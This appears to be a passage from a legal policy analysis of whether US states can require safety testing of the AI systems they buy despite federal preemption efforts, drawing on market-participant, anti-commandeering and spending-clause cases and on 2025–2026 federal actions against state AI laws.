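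*White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983) is closer to an AI contract, because the city's terms governed how its suppliers ran their operations. Boston's mayor had ordered that city residents make up at least half the workforce on construction projects the city paid for. Private contractors employed these workers, but the Court considered them, in an informal sense, to be working for the city, and upheld the order.

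*South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) set the limit on the doctrine. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that the buyer process it in Alaska before shipping it out. Four justices concluded that Alaska traded in timber but not in timber processing, and could not use its position as a seller to control buyers in a market where it did not trade. Two others would have left the question to the lower court. The two dissenters thought the distinction artificial, since Alaska could have sold only to companies that already owned processing plants in the state.

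Alaska's mistake was to attach a condition that still applied to the timber after the sale. An AI purchasing rule would more often place conditions on the developer than on what happens to the product after the sale. A state that buys a model for its benefits office participates in the market for that product, so its terms about the product resemble Boston's terms about its building sites. A term about models the developer sells only to banks looks more like Alaska's, because the state has no part in those sales.

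### Wisconsin's blacklist and Boston Harbor

The Commerce Clause exemption does not protect a state once Congress has legislated. The leading cases on this come from labour law. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on unions and private employers, has no express preemption clause, but courts infer two kinds of preemption from it. States may not regulate conduct that the Act even arguably protects or prohibits. They also may not regulate conduct that Congress meant to leave to market forces.

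Wisconsin kept a list of companies that had broken the NLRA three times within five years, and barred its agencies from buying from them for three years. The list included Gould, a Delaware corporation based in Illinois. Federal courts had enforced four labour-board orders against divisions it no longer owned, all of them outside Wisconsin. Wisconsin also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould components.

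In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies blacklisted for violating federal labour law. Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter violations. The Court concluded that the blacklist added a punishment to a federal scheme that already had its own remedies, and that it made no difference whether the state did this by fining companies or by refusing to buy from them. Four other states had similar laws, and each one reduced the federal labour board's control over enforcement. The ban was also punitive, because a company stayed on the list for three years whatever it did to improve.

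Wisconsin cited *Hughes*, *Reeves* and *White*, but the Court answered that those cases reflected concerns particular to the Commerce Clause and did not settle what a state may do when a federal statute is in place. Because government has a unique position of power, a state could not boycott labour-law violators even though a private company lawfully could.

*Gould* left room for state purchasing decisions that touch on labour matters, and seven years later the Court explained how much. A federal judge had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up Boston Harbor, a project estimated to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and would not excuse delays caused by labour disputes. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the construction unions. The unions promised not to strike for ten years, and in return contractors would recognise them and hire mainly through their hiring halls.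 The agency then required every successful bidder to accept the agreement, and an association of non-union contractors sued.

The contractors won 3–2 in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. The agency wanted the job done quickly and cheaply, as a private owner would, and its term applied only to that job. Wisconsin's blacklist, by contrast, had punished companies for conduct unrelated to their work for the state.

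*Boston Harbor* would also differ from an AI case because Congress had expressly allowed this kind of agreement in the construction industry. The agency was therefore using a tool that federal law had given private buyers. No federal statute expressly allows private buyers to demand safety tests from AI developers. Private buyers do not need that permission, but without it a state could not point to a similar sign that Congress approved.

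### Limits on spending conditions and penalties

California tried a narrower approach than Wisconsin's. It did business with companies regardless of their stance on unions, but barred employers from spending state grants, or state programme money above $10,000 a year, to encourage or discourage union organising. Employers had to keep records to prove they had complied. Violators had to repay the misused money to the state plus a penalty of twice that amount, and any taxpayer could sue.

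In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the NLRA preempted California's restrictions on employers' use of state money for speech about unions. Congress had chosen to leave non-coercive speech about unions unregulated, and California could not regulate it indirectly by attaching conditions to its money. The statute's preamble announced a labour policy, and its exceptions let employers use state money for some activities that helped unions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion Recap*, the two dissenters thought that states had broad authority to decide how to spend their own money.

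*Brown* shows how the doctrine would work if Congress barred state AI rules without imposing any federal duties, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. A developer would argue that Congress had deliberately left AI development to the market. A state that paid only for AI from companies with approved testing programmes would then need to show that this requirement protected its own purchases.

The Port of Los Angeles lost its case because of how it enforced its terms. Neighbourhood and environmental groups had blocked the port's expansion for almost ten years, so the port required trucking companies to sign an agreement before they could collect cargo. Among other things, each truck had to display a phone number for complaints, and its owner had to file a plan for off-street parking. To make the companies sign, the port made it a crime for a terminal operator to admit an unregistered truck,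 punishable by a fine of up to $500 or six months in prison.

In *American Trucking Associations v. Los Angeles* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted both requirements. The federal statute displaced state rules "having the force and effect of law" on trucking prices, routes and services. The Court agreed that this phrase excluded contracts that a state makes as an ordinary market participant. But the port had used criminal law, which no private landlord can do. It therefore did not matter that the port had a good business reason or that the penalties fell on the terminal operators instead of the truckers.

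Even after the ruling, a state contract without criminal penalties can be preempted. Wisconsin lost although it threatened no one with prison. A state can lose because it enforces its terms with powers that private buyers lack, or because it uses an ordinary refusal to buy to set policy for an industry.

### The two questions in *Cardinal Towing*

Bedford, Texas, a city of about 45,000 people, used to share out police towing jobs among local companies in rotation. In 1995 it decided to hire one company for all of them. Bidders had to guarantee that a truck would arrive within fifteen minutes and have access to a wrecker large enough to tow a tractor-trailer. One losing bidder sued under the same trucking statute that the port of Los Angeles later fell foul of. The Fifth Circuit's *Cardinal Towing & Auto Repair, Inc. v. City of Bedford, Texas* (1999) upheld the city's terms and reduced the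 Supreme Court's reasoning to two questions:

1. Does the measure essentially reflect the government's own interest in buying goods and services efficiently, judged by what private buyers typically do in similar circumstances?
2. Is the measure narrow enough to rule out the inference that its main goal was to encourage a general policy?

Bedford passed both tests. Its terms dealt with speed, equipment, insurance and record-keeping, and they applied only to the city's contract, not to a bidder's work for other customers. The appeals court contrasted this with a federal executive order that barred government contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Another appeals court had found that the NLRA preempted that order, partly because it would have forced any company seeking federal contracts to change its practices on all its projects.

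*Cardinal Towing* also extended the doctrine to express preemption, the kind in the AI proposals. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a ban on provisions with "the force and effect of law" suggests that courts should distinguish contracts from regulation. A state could make a similar argument from Section 121's wording, but the FRONTIER Act's broader wording leaves less room for it.

Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the two questions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Johnson v. Rancho Santiago Community College District* (2010) that a public body has to satisfy only one of them. The Sixth Circuit has accepted a much broader rule than Bedford's. It upheld as market participation a Michigan law that barred public bodies from requiring union agreements on any public construction project. OnLabor's *Notable Decision* described the ruling as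 a significant expansion of the doctrine to broad legislation with no limit on time or project. A legislature that required every agency to use the same AI testing terms would rely on these decisions, while a developer would prefer to sue in a court that followed *Cardinal Towing* closely.

### When using city property counts as regulation

Mobile-phone companies building 5G networks attach small antennas to poles, many of them on city streets. Cities charged for access, and AT&T reported that annual fees of $3,500 to $7,500 per site prevented it from installing equipment in Portland, Oregon. Federal law preempts local requirements that effectively prohibit telecommunications service. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared that fees above a city's reasonable costs could have that effect. It presumed that fees of up to $500 per application and $270 a year per site were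 lawful.

The cities argued that they were acting as landlords, as Massachusetts had acted as an owner in *Boston Harbor*. The FCC answered that a city controlling access to its streets acts as a regulator, even when it owns the poles. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit found this conclusion reasonable. It noted that cities manage their streets in the public interest, not for profit, and restrict access to meet public goals such as a tidy appearance. The court struck down some of the FCC's rules on the appearance of antennas but upheld its limits on fees.

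If Congress puts a federal agency in charge of AI testing, that agency could likewise declare that some state contract terms amount to regulation. Courts would defer to it less than the Ninth Circuit deferred to the FCC. The Ninth Circuit accepted the FCC's reasonable readings of ambiguous law under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A court would now interpret the statute itself, unless Congress had clearly left the choice to the agency. But the cities might well have lost without *Chevron*, because the Ninth Circuit also relied on its own earlier decisions about pipelines under city streets.

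The comparison with software purchases is imperfect because a phone company has to use a city's streets to serve that city, while an AI developer can decline a state's business and sell to everyone else. The court's emphasis on public goals is a greater problem for states, because it suggests that ownership alone will not protect a contract term designed mainly to benefit the public.

### The argument for an AI purchasing term

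A state defending a testing term in court would make an argument with three premises:

1. The state is buying a product for its own use.
2. The term serves that purchase.
3. Congress has not indicated that states may not buy on such terms.

If all three hold, the term is not regulation, and a statute that preempts only regulation does not reach it.

The first premise is easy to satisfy when an agency contracts and pays for a model. It fails if the state is giving out grants, as California was in *Brown*. It is also doubtful if the state enforces the terms as a government. A private buyer can withhold payment, claim damages or cancel, but it cannot fine a supplier for each day of breach, as Illinois can under its frontier law, or prosecute the supplier's executives. A state that wanted to keep the doctrine's protection would therefore limit itself to the remedies of an ordinary customer.

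The second premise will usually decide the case, and whether it holds depends on the purpose of the tests. Large companies often ask software suppliers for independent security audits, so a state that wants to know whether outsiders can extract residents' records from a chatbot is behaving like other buyers. Few private buyers ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on the public at large. A state has strong reasons to care about such weapons, but mostly as a government rather than as a buyer. Testing whether people can bypass a model's safeguards is easier to defend than testing for catastrophic capabilities, because anyone who bypasses a benefits chatbot's safeguards can misuse the state's own system.

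A legislature can weaken this premise by stating a regulatory purpose. A preamble announcing that the state will use its purchasing power to make the AI industry safer would be the developer's best evidence, as California's preamble was for the challengers in *Brown*. The state would do better to record what its agencies need, what private customers ask for and what past failures have cost it. A court would look beyond that record if the contract terms did not match it.

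The third premise depends on the federal statute. The 2025 moratorium's narrow exception would have counted against the state, while section 121 does not settle the point. The FRONTIER Act's purchasing exception would make the doctrine largely unnecessary for state agencies. Congress's power to forbid states to set such purchasing terms at all also depends on the anti-commandeering rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018).

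Congress can also restrict state purchasing by attaching conditions to federal funds. The Justice Department (2013) concluded in an opinion on federally funded highway contracts that state bidding rules probably break federal law if they exclude capable bidders for reasons unrelated to the efficient use of federal funds or the integrity of the bidding. The department did not find every rule that shrinks the pool of bidders unlawful, and it left individual cases to the highway agency. Federal money for AI systems may come with similar conditions, so a state would be safer applying unusual testing terms to purchases made with its own funds.

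### Three terms for an AI contract

Suppose section 121 is in force and a state wants a general-purpose model to help its benefits agency answer questions from the public. The agency could test the model it buys, demand tests of every model the developer makes, or refuse to deal with developers that oppose the state's AI laws. The state's argument that it is acting as a market participant is weaker for the second option than for the first, and weakest for the third.

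#### Testing the model the state buys

The agency requires that independent testers examine the version it will use and repeat the examination every six months. This term is clearly connected to the purchase. It resembles Bedford's requirement that a tow truck arrive within fifteen minutes, and a developer that refuses loses only the agency's business. To be safe, the agency should let a rejected developer compete again as soon as its model passes, because Wisconsin's fixed three-year ban looked like punishment.

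Many agencies will buy AI as part of other software, from small companies that pay a frontier developer for access to its model. The state can still ask for tests of the underlying model, because its staff will be using it. Wisconsin's refusal to buy products with Gould components was different, since nothing was wrong with the components.

The term could affect other customers, because if the testers find a way around the safeguards, the developer will probably repair the model for everyone. Under *Cardinal Towing*, that should not turn the term into regulation, because the test is what the contract requires, and this contract requires nothing for other customers. A term requiring the developer to fix the model for all its customers would lose the doctrine's protection.

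The main weakness in the state's position is breadth. One agency's contract resembles the one in *Boston Harbor*, but a statute imposing the same term on every agency's future purchases is broad in the way Wisconsin's blacklist was. The state could answer that large companies also use standard terms, which cost less than negotiating each contract separately, and the Sixth and Ninth Circuit decisions would support that answer. A term confined to the product should survive in most courts, but the outcome is less certain for a statewide mandate, especially one that requires tests before the developer releases the model.

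#### Testing every model the developer makes

If the agency required the same tests of all the developer's models, including unreleased ones, the requirement would probably fail under section 121. Like the Wisconsin rule that was struck down, it would cover conduct unrelated to the state's contract and would evidently be meant to change how a company behaves generally. It would fail the first *Cardinal Towing* question as well as the second, because the agency gets no better service when testers examine a model that a bank uses. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court similarly struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for doing business in Burma.

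The state could reply that private buyers sometimes set company-wide conditions, such as codes of conduct on child labour. But the Court held in *Gould* that private companies may boycott in ways that a state may not. The state could also argue that a developer careless with one model will be careless with others. That is a reasonable ground for considering a bidder's record when awarding a contract, but a much weaker one for requiring new tests of models the state will never use.

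A narrower version has better prospects. Developers often replace the model behind a subscription partway through a contract, so the state could require tests of any successor before the agency receives it. It could also ask for test results on an unreleased model from which the developer derived the product, or for an audit of the company systems that store the state's data. Each requirement has a link to the purchase that a court could check. None would apply to a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself.

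#### Refusing to buy from opponents of state AI law

Finally, the state refuses to buy from any developer that has lobbied against its AI laws or given money to a group that did. This term is unrelated to the product's quality, so it would fare badly under *Cardinal Towing*. Its main problem, though, is that it would very likely violate the First Amendment, which protects political speech and the right to petition the government.

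The Supreme Court has applied that protection to government contractors. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), an Illinois city dropped a towing company from its list after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The Court held that the company could sue. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), decided the same day, it let a rubbish haulier sue over the loss of his contract after he criticised the county. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for their first contract have the same protection, so a state might try to apply its ban only to newcomers. That would probably fail, because the state would be excluding them for the same political views.

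The purchasing exception in the FRONTIER Act would stop section 9 from preempting this term, but the term would still be invalid because an act of Congress cannot authorise a state to violate the First Amendment. The state could still require bidders to obey the laws in force, and could reject a bidder whose product fails a test, whatever that bidder had said about the legislation.

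## Whether Washington can stop a state setting its own terms

If Congress explicitly barred states from requiring safety tests of the AI they buy, or from restricting how their own employees use it, the market-participant doctrine would not protect the states. That doctrine rests on a presumption that Congress does not mean to interfere with ordinary purchasing, and an explicit ban overrides the presumption. A state would need a constitutional argument, and its best one is the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering states to pass, refrain from passing or administer laws.

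No current bill goes that far, and the FRONTIER Act would protect purchasing by state agencies. But a later Congress could repeal that exception, so a constitutional limit would give states more lasting protection.

### The case that Congress cannot

The Brady Act of 1993 ordered local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress may not order state or local officers to administer a federal programme.

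*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the rule to federal orders *not* to legislate. A 1992 statute made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting. New Jersey repealed much of its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. They argued that the statute, unlike the Brady Act, did not make the state do anything. The Court rejected this distinction because either way Congress was dictating what a legislature could enact.

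Most preemption clauses also tell states what they may not enact, so the Court then had to explain why ordinary preemption is lawful. It said a valid clause must rest on one of Congress's listed powers and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states. The Airline Deregulation Act passes this test. It is worded as a ban on state fare laws, but in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares. The betting provision failed because it gave bookmakers no such right and imposed no duty on them.

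A federal ban on testing terms in state contracts looks much like the betting provision. It would limit what a state may require without giving developers any new freedom, because they can already refuse the tests and sell to someone else. One of the Court's reasons for the rule, that voters need to know whom to blame, also applies. If a benefits chatbot leaked residents' records because Congress had barred the agency from asking for a security test, residents would blame the governor.

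### The case that Congress can

Congress has regulated states as employers and traders for decades. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a city transit authority had to pay the federal minimum wage and overtime. The majority stopped trying to identify traditional state functions that Congress could not regulate. It thought states' main protection was their influence over Congress.

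In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously rejected South Carolina's challenge to a federal law restricting states' sales of licensed drivers' names, addresses and photographs. The law regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate anyone else. It also covered private companies that resold the records, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress may impose such a rule on states alone.

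*Murphy* left both decisions standing. The Court wrote that the anti-commandeering rule does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and private actors engage". Buying software is such an activity. Federal law has overridden state purchasing rules in the cases on Wisconsin's blacklist and Massachusetts's Burma law, and the Court did not suggest in either case that the Constitution shields a state's purchasing from Congress.

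*Murphy* also left open whether Congress can order a state, and nobody else, to stay out of a line of business, a question that matters for purchasing. The 1992 statute barred states from running sports betting as well as from authorising it. The Court struck down the ban on running it too, but only because it thought Congress would not have wanted that ban to stand alone.

### Two ways to write the prohibition

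Much therefore depends on drafting. Congress could address a ban to the states alone:

> No state may require safety testing as a condition of buying an AI system.

Or it could give developers a right against all their customers:

> A developer whose system meets federal testing standards may sell it to public or private buyers without meeting any further testing requirement.

The ban addressed to states would probably be struck down if it applied to legislation, because a court would have to stretch to read it as regulating private companies. Federal lawyers would answer that it gives developers a right in substance, as the airline statute does. But developers would hold that right only against state governments, so it would be hard to distinguish from a command to the states. The states' position is weaker if Congress bars agencies from writing such terms into contracts and does not mention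 legislation. That version would regulate a state's commercial conduct, as the law in *Reno* did, and the Court would have to answer the question it avoided there.

The right against all customers would almost certainly survive in court, because it regulates private companies and treats a state like any other buyer. Its difficulty is political, since Congress would also have to stop banks and hospitals from asking software suppliers for security audits, as they routinely do. Congress could limit the right to sales to governments, but that would be something close to a ban on states. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), a case about the adoption of Native American children, the Court considered whether private parties really engaged in the activity that a supposedly even-handed rule covered, and found that they did. If the right covered only government sales, a court would find that private parties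 did not engage in the covered activity.

Even if a developer had a valid right, a state would not have to buy its product. An agency could decline to sign, or buy the product and test it afterwards with its own staff. A federal order to purchase a particular product would dictate how the state spends its money and would be much easier to challenge. A developer could ask a court to stop state officials from enforcing a forbidden term, but it generally could not collect damages, because Congress cannot use its commerce power to remove a state's immunity from suit. Cities and counties do not have this immunity.

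Rules for state staff are safer still. Suppose a state tells its caseworkers not to deny benefits on a chatbot's advice alone. Under *Garcia*, Congress can set those caseworkers' wages because it sets wages for nearly everyone. A federal rule that treated all employers alike would have to forbid every employer in the country to restrict its employees' use of AI, which no legislator has reason to want. A rule for state employers alone would dictate how a state carries out its own decisions. Courts also demand unmistakably clear language, as the Supreme Court did in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), before reading a federal statute to come between a state and its own subdivisions.

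### Conditions on federal money

Congress can often use funding conditions to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In 1984 it directed the transport secretary to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Supreme Court said such conditions must serve the general welfare, be stated unambiguously and relate to the federal interest in the programme. They may not require a state to violate the Constitution or put so much pressure on it that they become compulsion.

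The Court first struck down a funding condition as coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act threatened states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money. That was more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget, while South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget.

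These limits still allow Congress to restrict state AI purchasing in many ways. Congress could offer a grant to modernise benefits systems on the condition that states not impose their own testing requirements on AI they buy with it. The condition would concern how a state spends the grant, so *Dole* would pose little difficulty.

#### The broadband money

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to use money in this way without a new act of Congress. It targeted the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service to places without it. About half the money remained after states had planned their construction projects. Section 5 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the Commerce Department to make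 states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, the money for uses other than building networks. It also told every agency to consider whether it could withhold discretionary grants from states with such laws unless they signed a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant ran.

*NFIB* would be of limited use to a state that lost its broadband money. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* put the sum at risk in Missouri at $900 million, a one-off payment worth roughly 2 per cent of one year's state budget.

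The better objection is that Congress never set the condition. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, said at a hearing in June 2026 that the 2021 act "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The act lets the agency approve other uses for leftover money if they serve the programme's goals, but approving a use for the money is different from judging a state's unrelated laws. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a president could not withhold grants from cities that declined to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised it. The order partly addresses this objection by applying only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and by requiring Commerce to explain how conflicting state AI rules threaten broadband projects. Agencies have more freedom with discretionary grants,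 where Congress often lets them choose the criteria.

Commerce missed its 11 March 2026 deadline to issue the condition. Arielle Roth runs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the programme. She told the June hearing that "no final decision" had been made, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency opened another round of construction funding and left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance on 30 September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay hurts every state, including those with no AI laws to repeal, and Republican senators have also complained.

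A dispute over other state laws shows how such a condition might work. In November California accepted $1.4 billion from the programme, although consumer advocates warned that the terms could nullify the state's net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat traffic equally. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state still wanted to enforce that law and its rules obliging phone companies to offer service. Its utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

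California has a respectable argument, because *Dole* requires conditions to be unambiguous. But the state has signed the agreement. If Commerce treats enforcement of the net neutrality law as a breach, California may have to litigate with $1.4 billion at stake, and a cautious regulator might choose not to enforce the law.

### The Commerce list and the Litigation Task Force

The order also gave Commerce until 11 March to publish a list of burdensome state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to identify laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. A developer could argue that California's SB 53 belongs in the disclosure category because it requires the developer to publish its safety framework. Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for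 AI Preemption* that Commerce had published nothing by late June and that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January through a staff memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, Baker Botts notes that creating the task force displaced no state law, and expects Commerce to refer a law to it before it acts. But the order does not require a referral, and the Justice Department went to court without one.

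Its first case concerned Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which required AI companies to guard against outcomes that disadvantage protected groups. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

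Jung counts the case as the Task Force's first victory and writes that the court fully blocked enforcement within days, which probably overstates the result. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI would file only after the state finished writing its regulations. The agreement paused enforcement against xAI without a ruling that the law was unconstitutional. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) also reported that the department had not confirmed that the suit was part of the Task Force's work.

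Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one. The suit may have sped up the change, but Governor Jared Polis had already expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024.

In August the department intervened more cautiously in Minnesota, where a new law bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" images of people with AI. Penalties reach $500,000. xAI sued in July on First Amendment grounds and says a company can be liable without knowing what a user did. In its filing, the department argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. It took no side on whether the judge should block the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge heard the case on 19 August and said he would rule soon.

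Both suits began with a private company, and neither concerned a frontier safety law. Jung expects the department to have more difficulty in cases it brings alone. In November the department set up a separate task force on criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

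The Colorado argument could still matter when a state buys AI, because it rests on the Constitution and a purchasing exception in a preemption statute would not defeat it. A contract requiring a supplier to equalise results across racial groups could face the same challenge, but one requiring tests for security flaws would not.

### The FCC and the FTC

The order asked the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC was to begin within 90 days of the Commerce list, so Commerce's delay also held up the FCC.

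The FCC would also have trouble finding the authority to preempt state AI laws. Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, which does not cover a model's safety tests. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not bar states from adopting net neutrality rules when it had disclaimed the power to impose such rules itself. In December 2025, nearly two dozen state attorneys general, two of them Republicans, warned the FCC that courts would strike down any ruling that claimed to preempt state AI laws, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025).

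The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it steered a model's answers towards undisclosed objectives, such as correcting for historical injustice. A state law that required such steering would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with federal law (FTC, 2026). The commission named Colorado's law as its example.

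The theory has an obvious gap. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a company can avoid deception by telling users what its model aims to do, though the FTC would want the disclosure to be prominent. If a company can obey the state and make that disclosure, it can comply with both laws, which leaves little conflict to support preemption. The FTC could still argue that state liability pushes companies into distortions they cannot fully disclose.

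The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment. A joint comment from State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt its proposed policy statement and disputed the premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it would not bind courts, because a policy statement only announces how an agency intends to enforce a law.

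State purchasing terms mostly fall outside the FTC's deception theory. A state that asks a supplier for a model with certain safeguards knows about them. The FTC would have to argue that the supplier had deceived the residents who used the state's service, and a notice on the service would prevent any such deception.

### What the threats did in the state capitals

The administration has had more success with legislators than with courts. In Tennessee, Republican Senator Ken Yager sponsored a bill to regulate both frontier models and companion chatbots, and promoted it to a committee on 24 March 2026. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier-model provisions, according to MultiState.

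In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met objections that the state could lose its $900 million of broadband money. Bills on frontier AI in Utah, Nebraska and Florida stalled or were amended after federal pressure. Bills to protect children from companion chatbots kept moving, since the White House had said it would leave child safety to the states.

The Missouri threat worked even though Commerce had issued neither the condition nor the list of laws that would trigger it. Legislators had to decide how to vote with $900 million at risk and without knowing whether a court would uphold the condition.

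Federal pressure did not stop every state. Illinois passed its audit law in May and the governor signed it in July, though federal officials had not yet approved the state's broadband plan. California's was the only other plan still waiting. At the June hearing Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, noted with disbelief that the two unapproved states were also among the bluest. She asked whether Roth had orders to slow California's application or was holding the state to a different standard, and Roth denied both. New York also went ahead. All five states where frontier or liability bills faltered have Republican legislatures, and the three that enacted frontier laws have Democratic ones, so federal pressure seems to work mainly through party loyalty.

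Federal pressure is also only part of the explanation. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that governors had already vetoed or derailed broad AI bills they thought too hard on the industry, and that legislators were returning with narrower ones. State AI regulation still expanded during 2026, according to a report from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, covered by Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

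None of these federal measures has singled out state purchasing, insurance supervision or professional licensing. The Colorado case came nearest, because the original law covered AI used in insurance decisions, among many other things, but the suit challenged the law's general duty to prevent discrimination, not the state's supervision of insurers. The White House's promise to leave state purchasing alone applies only to the legislation it would propose. Commerce could still list a purchasing statute as onerous, and an agency could still require a state to suspend the statute in order to receive a grant. The state could then keep its testing terms only if it could do without the grant.

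## Earlier attempts to govern by purchase

Since 1996, states have several times used their buying power on matters that federal law controlled, or that federal officials said it controlled. Massachusetts tried to get companies to leave Burma, and regulators around Los Angeles tried to cut pollution from vehicle fleets. Six governors tried to preserve net neutrality after the federal government repealed it. California stopped buying from carmakers that opposed its emissions rules. The measures that held up best in court did not always change suppliers' behavior.

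### The Massachusetts boycott of Burma

In June 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. Officials kept a "restricted purchase list" of companies that had any operations in the country, lent to its government or promoted trade in Burmese gems, timber, oil or gas. An agency could still buy from a listed company if it was buying certain medical supplies, if it had an essential need and too few other bids, or if every rival's bid was more than 10 per cent higher.

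Massachusetts bought more than $2 billion of goods and services a year, according to *National Foreign Trade Council v. Natsios* (1999), the First Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the state's Burma law. In 1998 the law's restricted purchase list held 346 companies, 44 of them American. Companies responded to the law well before any court ruled on it, and at least three that left Burma gave it as a reason. Cultural Survival, an indigenous-rights organisation, names Apple, Eastman Kodak, Hewlett-Packard, Philips and the Japanese builder Obayashi among the companies that withdrew after the law passed.

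Companies also faced pressure from outside Massachusetts. The Irrawaddy's *Foreign Companies Withdrawn from Burma* attributes Heineken's departure in June 1996 largely to boycotts by Dutch campaigners, and the clothing company Eddie Bauer had left more than a year before the law existed. By late 1998, about 30 state and local governments had passed similar laws aimed at Burma and other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massachusetts' 'Burma Law' Struck Down*. The companies' statements are good evidence that the Massachusetts law contributed to their departures, but they do not show how many would have left without it.

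Japan, the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations also protested to Washington about the law. Japan and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization that it broke an agreement on government purchasing.

Congress had passed its own sanctions on Burma three months after Massachusetts acted, and those sanctions decided the case. The Supreme Court struck down the state law without dissent in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), because it obstructed the federal statute in three ways:

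- Congress had let the president lift sanctions if Burma's government improved or if national security required it. The state's boycott had no end date, so the president had less to bargain with.
- Congress had aimed at new investment by Americans and exempted contracts to buy or sell goods. Massachusetts also penalised foreign companies, existing investments and ordinary sales.
- Congress had told the president to build a common strategy with other countries. American diplomats were instead spending their meetings with European officials on the Massachusetts law.

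Massachusetts argued that it shared Congress's goal and that some companies could comply with both sets of rules. The Court replied that a shared goal does not remove a conflict over means. The state also pointed out that Congress had known about the boycott and had not expressly preempted it. The Court gave this little weight, because Congress may stay silent when it expects courts to apply ordinary conflict preemption. In a footnote, the Court rejected the argument that the state was only spending its own money, as it had in the case of Wisconsin's blacklist.

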